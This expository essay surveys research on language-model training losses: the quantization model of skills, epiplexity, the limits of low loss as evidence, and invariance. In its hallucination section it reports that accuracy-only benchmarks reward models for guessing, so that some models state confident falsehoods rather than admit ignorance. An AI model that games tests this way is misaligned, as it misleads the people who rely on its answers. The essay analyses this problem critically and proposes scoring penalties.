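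Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured how much the mixture of training data can affect performance. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text from 30 sources. The models averaged 42.2 per cent on ten tests when the sources were sampled in proportion to their size, and 43.3 per cent when the mixture was adjusted during training. The gain was 2.5 points on questions about everyday physics, 2 points on school science, and 0.3 points on guessing the last word of a passage. The differences are small, but the architecture, the amount of text and the loss formula were the same.

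### The quantization model

That the data contain many questions doesn't yet explain why the loss falls so smoothly as a model learns to answer them. Michaud and colleagues propose a mechanism. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta by analogy with Max Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and at any moment a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained model acquires the most useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the share of predictions that depend on the kth quantum is

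pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

for some positive number α. Suppose the average loss is b on predictions whose quantum the model lacks, and a on the others. A model with the first n quanta then has the loss

L = a + (b − a) · (share of predictions that need a later quantum) ≈ a + constant/n^α

This is a power law of the same kind as the terms in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

When α = 1, the frequency of skill k is proportional to 1/k², so 61 per cent of cases need the first skill, 15 per cent the second and 7 per cent the third.

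| Skills learned | Cases still uncovered | Cases that need the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

Only 0.006 per cent of cases require the hundredth most common skill, so learning it barely changes the average loss. The same is true of learning to resolve the pronoun in Winograd's sentence. Thousands of these small drops together look like a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues use this to explain how the loss can fall predictably as models grow while particular abilities appear suddenly.

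The model also predicts how much more parameters or more data should help. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many. Extra data help less, because the remaining quanta are rarer and a network needs some minimum number of examples of each. If that minimum is 1,000, the network needs about 164,000 cases to learn the tenth skill in the table and 16 million to learn the hundredth. In general, the excess loss should fall with the number of parameters N and the number of examples D as

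N^(−α) and D^(−α/(α+1))

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for parameters was 0.34. From this, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, close to the 0.28 they found. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills in sequence and finishing one starts the next. This model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which the paper describes as closer to published results. Both models fail if skill frequencies fall off only as 1/k, because they then predict that adding parameters wouldn't help.

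### Looking for the steps

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a task with the structure they had assumed. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one a network must predict whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The network isn't given the positions, and using only two of them is no better than guessing. Some subtasks are much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned the subtasks separately, roughly from the most common to the rarest, and the loss on each stayed flat before dropping suddenly. The average loss across subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law in network size, training time and the amount of data.

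The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters by the researchers' count, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They call the second kind "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that each such token depends on several quanta. They concede that it might be simpler to say that models improve gradually.

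They also tried to count quanta in the smallest Pythia model. If two predictions rely on the same skill, their gradients should point in similar directions, so they sorted 10,000 confident, correct predictions into groups with similar gradients. Many groups made sense. In one, the next token always continued a numerical sequence. On a logarithmic chart, the group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24. The scaling exponent they had measured for Pythia, 0.083, implied a slope of −1.08. The two slopes agree within the uncertainty, which they put at 0.2 or more, but the test is weak. The 0.083 describes how the whole loss falls, whereas the theory concerns the excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for the excess loss would imply a slope of −1.34, which fits just as well.

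*What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that the groups often don't match skills a person would recognise, and that the theory treats skills as independent when many build on others.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address the problem of tokens that depend on several skills. They follow the loss on each example separately, and split each change in it among the directions in which the parameters moved. To a first approximation, the part due to one direction is

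slope of the example's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a model that learns to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves picked out the positions of the digits. Grouping them by the split curves also picked out carrying, which the ordinary curves had hidden. The researchers also found interpretable groups in English text. This is some of the better evidence that smooth learning curves conceal sudden gains, although the method assumes that a skill has a fixed direction, which they admit may not hold in practice.

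Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the assumption that skills are independent. In their version,

time to learn a skill ∝ its difficulty, given what the network already knows / share of cases that need it

Raising a number to the eighth power, for example, is hard to learn from scratch, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. They tested the theory on tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. With 64 equally complex tasks, the network tended to learn the more common ones earlier (the rank correlation was −0.80), and the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task.

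In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with one that all the tasks shared, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. A network that has learned only the private parity can determine the answer half of the time, when that parity is 0. Otherwise both answers are equally likely, so its average loss should be half a bit. On the task examined most closely, the loss did level off near half a bit, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

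Minniti and colleagues also varied how often the network had to solve "parent" tasks and the "child" tasks built from them. When the child tasks were 1.1 times as common, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently through shortcuts that bypassed the parents. The functions were the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence that the data mixture can determine how a network solves a problem as well as which problems it solves. But parity tasks allow no partial credit, so these experiments can't show that models learn language in steps.

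### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues try to measure in bits how much a model can learn from a dataset, rather than list the skills in the text. They begin with three claims that information theory seems to support but practice seems to contradict.

One claim is that a deterministic computation can't create information. Yet developers improve models with synthetic data, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess from little more than the rules. Another is that the order of the data doesn't affect how much information they contain. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left. The last is that a model trained to minimise its loss can at best match the process that generated its data, and so can't learn anything that wasn't in that process.

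Finzi and colleagues trace all three paradoxes to the assumption of an observer with unlimited time to compute, which both Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov complexity make. They therefore consider only programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program P* that gives the shortest total code for program and data together, as in the earlier formula for Occam's razor. The two parts of that total, the program's length and the expected loss added up over the whole dataset, get names of their own:

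epiplexity: S = length of P*

time-bounded entropy: H = expected value of log₂ (1/P*(X))

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structure that an observer with a given time limit can usefully extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom number generator shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. But if the generator is secure, nobody can predict the next bit in any reasonable time, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The epiplexity is close to zero, since a very short program can model every bit as a coin toss. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, on the standard but unproven assumption that secure generators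 exist.

Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler of their methods uses prequential coding, and adds up the amount by which the loss on each new piece of data exceeds the final loss:

S ≈ Σ (loss when the network first meets the data − loss of the finished network)

This is the area between the curve and its final level on a chart of the loss against training tokens. In the earlier example, where a network's loss fell from 10 bits to 3 over a million tokens, this area is the 3.5 million bits attributed to the model. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for repetitive data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

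The estimate is crude because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. In it, a second network learns from text that the first one generates, and the code length is roughly the sum of the KL divergences between the two networks during training. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but both methods rank datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

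### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to show that computation can create information. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

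| Rule | New value of a cell | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

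Applying rule 15 for 48 steps only shifts the row sideways. Rules 30 and 54 are the same formula with the cell and its left neighbour exchanged, yet these models could learn nothing from rule 30's data and went on learning from rule 54's. So what a model learns can be complex even when the rule that generated its data is simple. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which training on automata of rule 54's class helped most with other tasks.

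A variation on this experiment bears on the third paradox. An observer with enough time could predict rule 54's output by applying the rule repeatedly, which takes only a short program. An observer with less time has to learn about the larger patterns that move along the row and collide. Finzi and colleagues had models predict the row after 64 steps, either directly or by writing out 16 intermediate stages. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they received more computation. Above a certain compute budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the short program. The models with less computation had learned more structure than the rule contains.

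Hidden information can have a similar effect. In Sutskever's example of the detective novel, the author may have picked the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, so only the reader has to work backwards. Finzi and colleagues imitated this by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells from the model. The loss reached its theoretical minimum, but as they hid more cells, epiplexity grew and the computation required grew exponentially, as it would if the model were trying every possibility.

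In an easier version, a sequence built from eight symbols followed random transition probabilities. The model received some of these probabilities and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that used the given probabilities and estimated the others, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. Epiplexity was higher than when the model received all of the probabilities or none of them. This is good evidence that a predictor can do more than copy the process behind its data, at least when the hidden quantities can be inferred from the data.

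### Order and transfer

Suppose a text lists two large prime numbers followed by their product. The product is easy to predict. If the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it, which is much harder, though the text contains the same numbers. Finzi and colleagues prove that for functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the time-bounded entropy depends on the order of the input and output.

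They tested the effect on real data with games from the chess website Lichess. Some models received each game's moves and then its final position, while others received the position first. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, explains that the order doesn't change the underlying distribution, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss either way. Real models can easily work out the final position from the moves, but have difficulty reconstructing the moves from the final position. With enough computation, the models that received the position first had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, but this difference disappeared when computation was very limited.

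Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned models of 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. But the models trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead, and by how much, on a nine-level scale, even though that order had made their loss worse.

The proposed explanation is that the harder order forced the models to represent the board in more detail. But the evaluation task, like the harder order, begins with a written position. Models trained on that order had practised reading positions, while the others had only practised writing them at the end of a game. The advantage vanished on the puzzles, which consisted of moves. The result clearly shows a higher loss accompanying better transfer, but it doesn't establish that epiplexity was the cause.

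### Text and images

Training on text seems to give models broader abilities than training on images, and Finzi and colleagues think epiplexity helps to explain why. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, using at most 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then pictures, though epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. The pictures contained the most information overall, but more than 99 per cent of it was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

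For larger datasets they used published scaling laws, in which the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β. The area under such a curve has a simple formula. With unlimited computation and a dataset of n tokens, the epiplexity is approximately

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · n^(1−β)

The fitted constants for text are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. Putting the constants for each kind of data into the formula, and converting to bits, gives these estimates for a trillion tokens:

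| Data | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Time-bounded entropy (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 |
| Images of 32 × 32, in learned codes | 14 | 4,800 |
| Video, in learned codes | 7 | 1,660 |
| Images of 32 × 32, as raw pixels | 5 | 3,330 |

By this estimate, text has 18 times as much learnable structure as raw pixels, although it looks less random. Learned codes, which replace groups of pixels with entries from a dictionary, nearly triple the figure for images, perhaps because they let the model attend to larger features. Epiplexity therefore depends heavily on how developers present the data. A token of text also covers far more of the world than a pixel does, so comparing equal numbers of tokens favours text. These figures fit the view that text gives a model more to learn than images do, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the subject matter and how much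 from the encoding.

### Choosing data by epiplexity

If epiplexity measures how much a model can learn from data, developers should be able to use it to choose training data. Finzi and colleagues re-examined Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. Its inventors had tested it on models with 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens, and found that it improved scores on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues showed that it had also selected data with higher epiplexity, although its inventors had not designed it to do so. They note that such data tend to have a higher loss, because there is more left to learn from them. Someone who chose data for a low training loss would therefore have avoided them.

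Su and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, tested the idea more directly. They trained separate small models on the five largest sources in the Pile, an older collection of text, and compared each source's epiplexity with the average score on seven tests. The correlation was 0.88. With only five points this is barely significant, and it may arise because general web text resembles the tests more than medical papers do. They achieved their gain from 42.2 to 43.3 per cent by choosing the mixture according to predicted growth in epiplexity. Adaptive Data Optimization reached 42.8 per cent in the same experiment, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the new measure.

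They also trained a generator to write synthetic text for a copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Its epiplexity reward was given when training on the generator's latest text made GPT-2 better at predicting all the text the generator had written so far. When they instead rewarded text that was easy to predict, the generator repeated itself. When they rewarded only progress on the latest batch, it drifted towards noise. With the epiplexity reward, GPT-2's average score on seven language tasks, after fine-tuning, rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from a generator with no reward raised the score to 76.0, so the reward contributed little. GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary web text got worse with the epiplexity reward, rising from 24.7 to 27.4.

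### What the learner contributes

When Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with generators and learners that started from random parameters, the gain disappeared. The synthetic text helped only networks that had already learned a lot from real text.

A program that only counts which word follows each pair of words is a problem for the strong version of the view that the data supply the complexity. It can be fitted to the same trillions of tokens with the same loss, but it will never translate or write software, because it can't represent most of the patterns in the text. Data determine what there is to learn, while the architecture, the training algorithm and the amount of computation determine how much of it a model learns. Even epiplexity doesn't separate the two, since it is defined for an observer with a particular time limit. For the rule 54 automaton, how much structure there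 was to learn depended on how much the model could compute.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity describes how much structure is available in principle, independently of how learning takes place. The estimates, however, come from real training runs, so they reflect what gradient descent achieved with one type of network. They don't show whether another network would have found something else in the same data, or how the first one used the bits it absorbed.

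Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task. It measures how much a model has learned, regardless of what. In their chess experiment, the additional structure was associated with better evaluation of positions but made no difference to performance on puzzles. A developer who wants a model to be good at a particular task still has to find data from which it can learn that task.

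## The case that low loss does not show the right thing was learned

A low loss doesn't show how a model achieved it. Two models with the same loss on one body of text can behave differently on another, and they can also respond differently to further training.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this should change what deep learning theorists study. For years, theorists asked why a network that fits its training data also does well on held-out data. Large language models do well on both, but a low held-out loss doesn't guarantee their other abilities, so Reizinger and colleagues ask where those abilities come from.

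### Different models with the same loss

Their simplest example is an artificial language in which every sentence is a row of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. The language has two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The opening abaa breaks the second rule, so no sentence begins that way, but a model will still continue it if someone types it in. One model might add bb, which satisfies the first rule by making three of each letter. Another might add aaa, which breaks both rules. This difference does not affect the loss. In the formula for the KL divergence, Σ p log (p/q), the true probability p is zero for every text that begins with abaa, so what a model does after that opening adds nothing to the sum. Statisticians call such behaviour non-identifiable, because no amount of data from the language could determine it.

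Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer on this language and gave it eight-letter openings that no sentence has. Averaged over 20 training runs, its continuations obeyed the first rule 43.7 per cent of the time. They then trained two more models with an additional loss term, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three models reached the same loss on held-out sentences, but their success with the impossible openings varied widely. This is clear evidence that such models can't be told apart by their loss, although the worst one was deliberately trained with misleading examples.

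Natural language has no such sharp boundary, since almost any string of words could appear somewhere. If every text has some chance of appearing, only one distribution minimizes the expected loss. But a model can come extremely close to the minimum and still lack an important ability. Suppose a prompt lists English words with their French equivalents, and the true probabilities for the last French word are 0.6 for the right one and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that swaps these two probabilities but is otherwise perfect incurs an average of 0.3 extra bits of loss on each such list. If only one text in a million contains one, the expected loss rises by 0.0000003 bits per text, yet the model's most likely answer on these lists is always wrong.

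Reizinger and colleagues prove a general version of this for text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states. In 2022 Xie and colleagues had proved that a perfect predictor of such text can learn a task from examples in its context. Reizinger and colleagues alter that predictor only on texts in the form of a prompt. Long prompts are so improbable that the KL divergence between the two predictors can be made arbitrarily small, yet the altered predictor still gives the wrong answer. Like Li and Teng's altered predictor, this one is a worst case. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, even small Transformers whose loss is only roughly minimal learn from their context.

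Their last case is that two models can compute exactly the same function with different parameters and then change differently during fine-tuning. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v. It returns the input unchanged if u and v are both 1, and also if u is 10 and v is 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product uv in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. With the same data and step size, the product therefore changes about 50 times as much in the second model.

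Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Liu and others embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its predictions. Training the larger network led to different parameters with the same pre-training loss, but accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10 per cent, which the pre-training loss could not have predicted.

### Accuracy and confidence

Even on a single set of questions, the loss can favour a model that is wrong more often, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Petar Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind, isolates the effect with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer the same probability c every time, and is right in a share a of cases. Its average loss is

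L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln (1 − c)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The formula gives these losses for four models:

| Share of answers correct | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 |

The model that is right 80 per cent of the time has a lower loss than the one that is right 85 per cent of the time but is 99 per cent confident in its answers. The overconfident model incurs a loss of 4.6 nats on each mistake, and it would have to be right 89 per cent of the time to match the other model's loss. Too little confidence also raises the loss. The model in the bottom row is the most accurate of the four, but its low confidence gives it a higher loss than the model that is right 80 per cent of the time.

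Whether this is a defect depends on how people use the model. A doctor who acts on a stated certainty of 99 per cent has good reason to avoid a model that is wrong 15 per cent of the time. If a program just takes the model's most probable answer, only accuracy matters. Developers can reduce a model's confidence without changing its answers, which lowers the overconfident model's loss in the table from 0.70 to 0.42. But to know how much to reduce it, they need examples with known answers from the kind of text the model will process.

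Veličković and colleagues tested whether a lower loss still goes with better answers when inputs are longer than those seen in training. They trained a Transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On held-out strings of the same lengths, copies with a lower loss were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with a lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on these longer strings had one of the highest losses and was also among the most confident. Transformers are notoriously bad at extending this task to longer strings, so the result may not carry over to tasks on which they generalize better. But people would most like to rely on the loss when the text is unfamiliar, because they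 often have no other measure of quality for it.

### Mistakes that the average hides

The same paper proves a theorem about long texts, in which averaging can make a mistake almost invisible. The task is to copy a string of bits. Suppose there is an endless string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than a half. Then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, and on which its average loss is below

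−ln (1 − γ) + ε

for any positive ε chosen in advance. If the model is completely certain of the endless string, its loss on the strings it gets wrong approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof uses a 2025 result by Pasten and colleagues, who showed that standard Transformers are continuous in a particular sense. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for both. Flipping one bit in a 10,000-bit string that the model can copy changes 0.01 per cent of the positions. If that change is small enough, the model still writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. If it gives a probability of 99.9 per cent to each bit it writes, the mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but raises the average loss per bit only from 0.0010 to 0.0017.

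Continuity also weakens the training signal. Veličković and colleagues show that as the loss on the original string approaches zero, so does the gradient from the altered string, which makes gradient descent less and less able to correct the error.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The model must copy one string with steady confidence at every length, which nobody can verify for a real system. It must also always write the most probable bit, though a version for random sampling gives a similar result when the model is confident enough. Any average over tokens has the same problem, even without the logarithm. For example, a plain count of correct bits would score the faulty copy at 99.99 per cent. Scoring the whole string as right or wrong would catch the error.

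To check the theory, the researchers compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. They used a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters. As the strings got longer, both models became less likely to write the final 1, while their losses on the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to the line, but the trend was the same.

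### Hallucination

Good prediction can itself lead a model to state falsehoods. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pre-training would lead models to produce false statements even if the training text contained none. A model could avoid stating false birthdays by predicting true text perfectly or by always writing "I don't know". But a real model learns from a finite amount of text and has to assign probabilities even where it lacks the facts. If a text is about to give the birthday of someone the model has never encountered, the best the model can do is give each of the 365 days about the same probability,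 for a loss of 8.5 bits. If it then generates a date from those probabilities, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Their theorem relates writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid text and half are random errors. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

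share of false statements written ≥ 2 · (share misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the data. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. No pattern separates the true dates from the false ones, so a model misjudges many statements about people it hasn't read about. It must then also write many false statements, unless δ is large.

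Training on the cross-entropy loss tends to keep δ small. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains this by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. The slope of the loss under this rescaling has size δ, so if δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and gradient descent will usually find it. A model with small δ matches the data in this respect and is called calibrated.

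Kalai and colleagues derive an approximate minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that had occurred only once to estimate the probability that the next one would be new. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They found no such statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that the text repeats, such as references to books and articles.

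The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor predictor of ordinary text. Developers who want a truthful model therefore have to give up some of pre-training's fit to that text.

Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that survive later training on another single number, the test score. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores more on average than saying "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting points for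 errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises a model's average score only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

### Probability and truth

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect a predictor to be truthful. In a talk, *The Fiction Machine* (2024), Léon Bottou imagined a machine that can continue any story in a way that makes sense to readers. What is true in a story needn't be true in the world, so nobody should expect such a machine to tell the truth. In a later article with the same title, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) argue that language models are best understood this way. They don't regard this as a defect, because they consider the ability to make up stories essential to intelligence. To understand why a general lost a battle, for instance, people imagine what would have happened if he had chosen differently, and fill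 in the details from what they have read about other battles, some of them fictional.

Minimizing the cross-entropy loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to its training text. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), David Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery, so a true statement can have a low likelihood. And if developers filled the training text with the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, the loss would reward a model for repeating it.

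Lopez-Paz illustrates the problem with a network trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand. The network learns to label green pictures as cows and sandy ones as camels, and memorises the few exceptions. It makes no errors in training, but mislabels new pictures of cows on beaches. He also considers a Transformer trained to add three-digit binary numbers. There are only 64 pairs of such numbers, so the network can memorise all the sums without learning to carry. It may then fail on four-digit numbers. Even a network that carries correctly on three digits could do something else on four, because the training loss doesn't depend on what it does there.

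Lopez-Paz proposes invariance as an alternative standard, an idea he takes mainly from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick held that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible changes of perspective. People trust that Paris is the capital of France because independent sources agree on it, and Lopez-Paz wants models to find that kind of agreement. In machine learning, the different perspectives are datasets from different circumstances, and researchers call these datasets environments.

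An example from a 2019 paper that he co-wrote puts this into numbers. A quantity Y equals its cause X₁ plus random noise, and X₂ is an imprecise measurement of Y. Both X₁ and the noise in Y have a standard deviation of e, which differs between environments, while the measurement error always has a standard deviation of 1. A program has to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. In an environment where e = 3, the weights that minimize the squared error are 0.1 for X₁ and 0.9 for X₂. One can compare this predictor with one that uses only the cause:

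| Predictor | Average squared error when e = 3 | Average squared error when e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 · X₁ + 0.9 · X₂ | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| X₁ alone | 9 | 0.01 |

The predictor that uses both inputs has the lower training error, but it relies mostly on a consequence of Y. When the noise in Y almost disappears, its error is 81 times that of the predictor that uses only X₁. The best weight for X₁ alone is 1 in every environment, which is what Lopez-Paz means by invariance. However, the predictor that uses both inputs is still better whenever e is above about 0.9, so someone who expected noisy conditions would be right to choose it.

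Lopez-Paz acknowledges that nobody has a general method for deciding which changes of perspective are admissible. In 2019 he and others proposed invariant risk minimization, which looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. He concedes there was little evidence that it worked better than ordinary training. For language models he now suggests asking the same question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and keeping only what the answers have in common. He offers this as a sketch and reports no experiments. This method wouldn't correct an error that runs through the whole training text, because all the answers come from the same model.

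### What broader data and training biases can do

An obvious remedy for the cow problem is to add pictures of cows on beaches. Suppose the background suggests the wrong animal in 5 per cent of pictures. A calibrated model that uses only the background has a loss of 0.29 bits per picture. If the share rises to 50 per cent, the background carries no information about the animal and the loss rises to 1 bit. More varied data therefore increase the loss from relying on the shortcut, so training more strongly favours learning what a cow looks like. A network can avoid this extra loss by memorising the exceptions, but only if it sees them repeatedly, which is rare in the pre-training of language models.

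Lopez-Paz considers the main objection to his view to be that enough training data might cover every correlation in every environment, so a model would need no separate principle of invariance. He answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so people will always use models partly on unfamiliar material. Both points seem right. Broader data have removed many shortcuts, but they can't include situations that haven't arisen yet. They also don't solve the birthday problem, because a larger collection of text brings in more facts that appear only once.

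Defenders of the loss can also point out that training doesn't pick at random among models with equal loss. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) works out which one gradient descent selects in a simple setting. A fixed list of numbers represents each context, and training adjusts only the last layer, which turns these numbers into scores for the tokens. If the lists are longer than the number of distinct contexts, there are generally infinitely many ways for the loss to approach its minimum. In one of the paper's examples, "doctor" or "lawyer" might follow "She is excellent at her role as a", but "run" would not. Gradient descent matches the observed frequencies of the tokens that do occur, so if "doctor" is twice as common as "lawyer", its score ends up higher by ln 2. It also keeps lowering the scores of tokens that never occur, adjusting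 the layer in the direction that separates them most clearly from the others.

This proves that the training method can determine what the loss does not. It doesn't show that the result will be what people want, and in a real language model the representations also change during training. Reizinger and colleagues also credit such biases for their Transformer's success with impossible openings, but that model still broke the rule in 56.3 per cent of cases. Laboratory tests of what networks represent give a better idea of how often training finds the intended solution. Relying on these biases also concedes part of the sceptics' case, because if a model behaves well due to its architecture and training method, its low loss alone is not evidence that it will.

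### Predicting representations instead of tokens

Most proposals to replace the cross-entropy loss would still train the model on a single number. Invariant risk minimization, for example, minimizes the total error over all environments, subject to a condition. A better-known alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A JEPA model converts each observation into a list of numbers, called a representation, and learns to predict one representation from another. In its simplest form, the loss is

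L = ‖prediction from what the model has seen − representation of what it has not seen‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists.

The argument for this approach is that much of what a camera records is unpredictable or irrelevant. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, gives the example of a robot reaching for a cup. The robot needs to anticipate how the cup will move when the gripper touches it, but not every reflection on its surface. A model that predicts pixels has to account for the reflections, while a JEPA model can leave them out of its representations. This fits Finzi and colleagues' finding that small pictures consist mostly of random detail. The argument is weaker for text because writers have already left out most irrelevant detail.

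Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned from video and then from recordings of robots, completed 65 to 80 per cent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. These laboratory tests show that the approach can produce useful abilities, but not that it would do better than predicting tokens at the things language models are good at.

The JEPA loss is also harder to interpret than the cross-entropy loss. A model that gave every observation the same representation would have a loss of zero despite having learned nothing, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this. Halving all the numbers in the representations and predictions would divide the loss by four without making the model any better. The cross-entropy loss at least measures every model against the same text. So even if predicting representations turns out to be the better training signal, its loss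 would be weaker evidence of what a model had learned.

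## Whether one reward can say what an agent should do

The cross-entropy loss compares a model's predictions with text that already exists. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, has to choose actions, and often there are no correct actions for it to copy. Reinforcement learning trains it to obtain a high total reward, so its designers have to express the goal as a single number.

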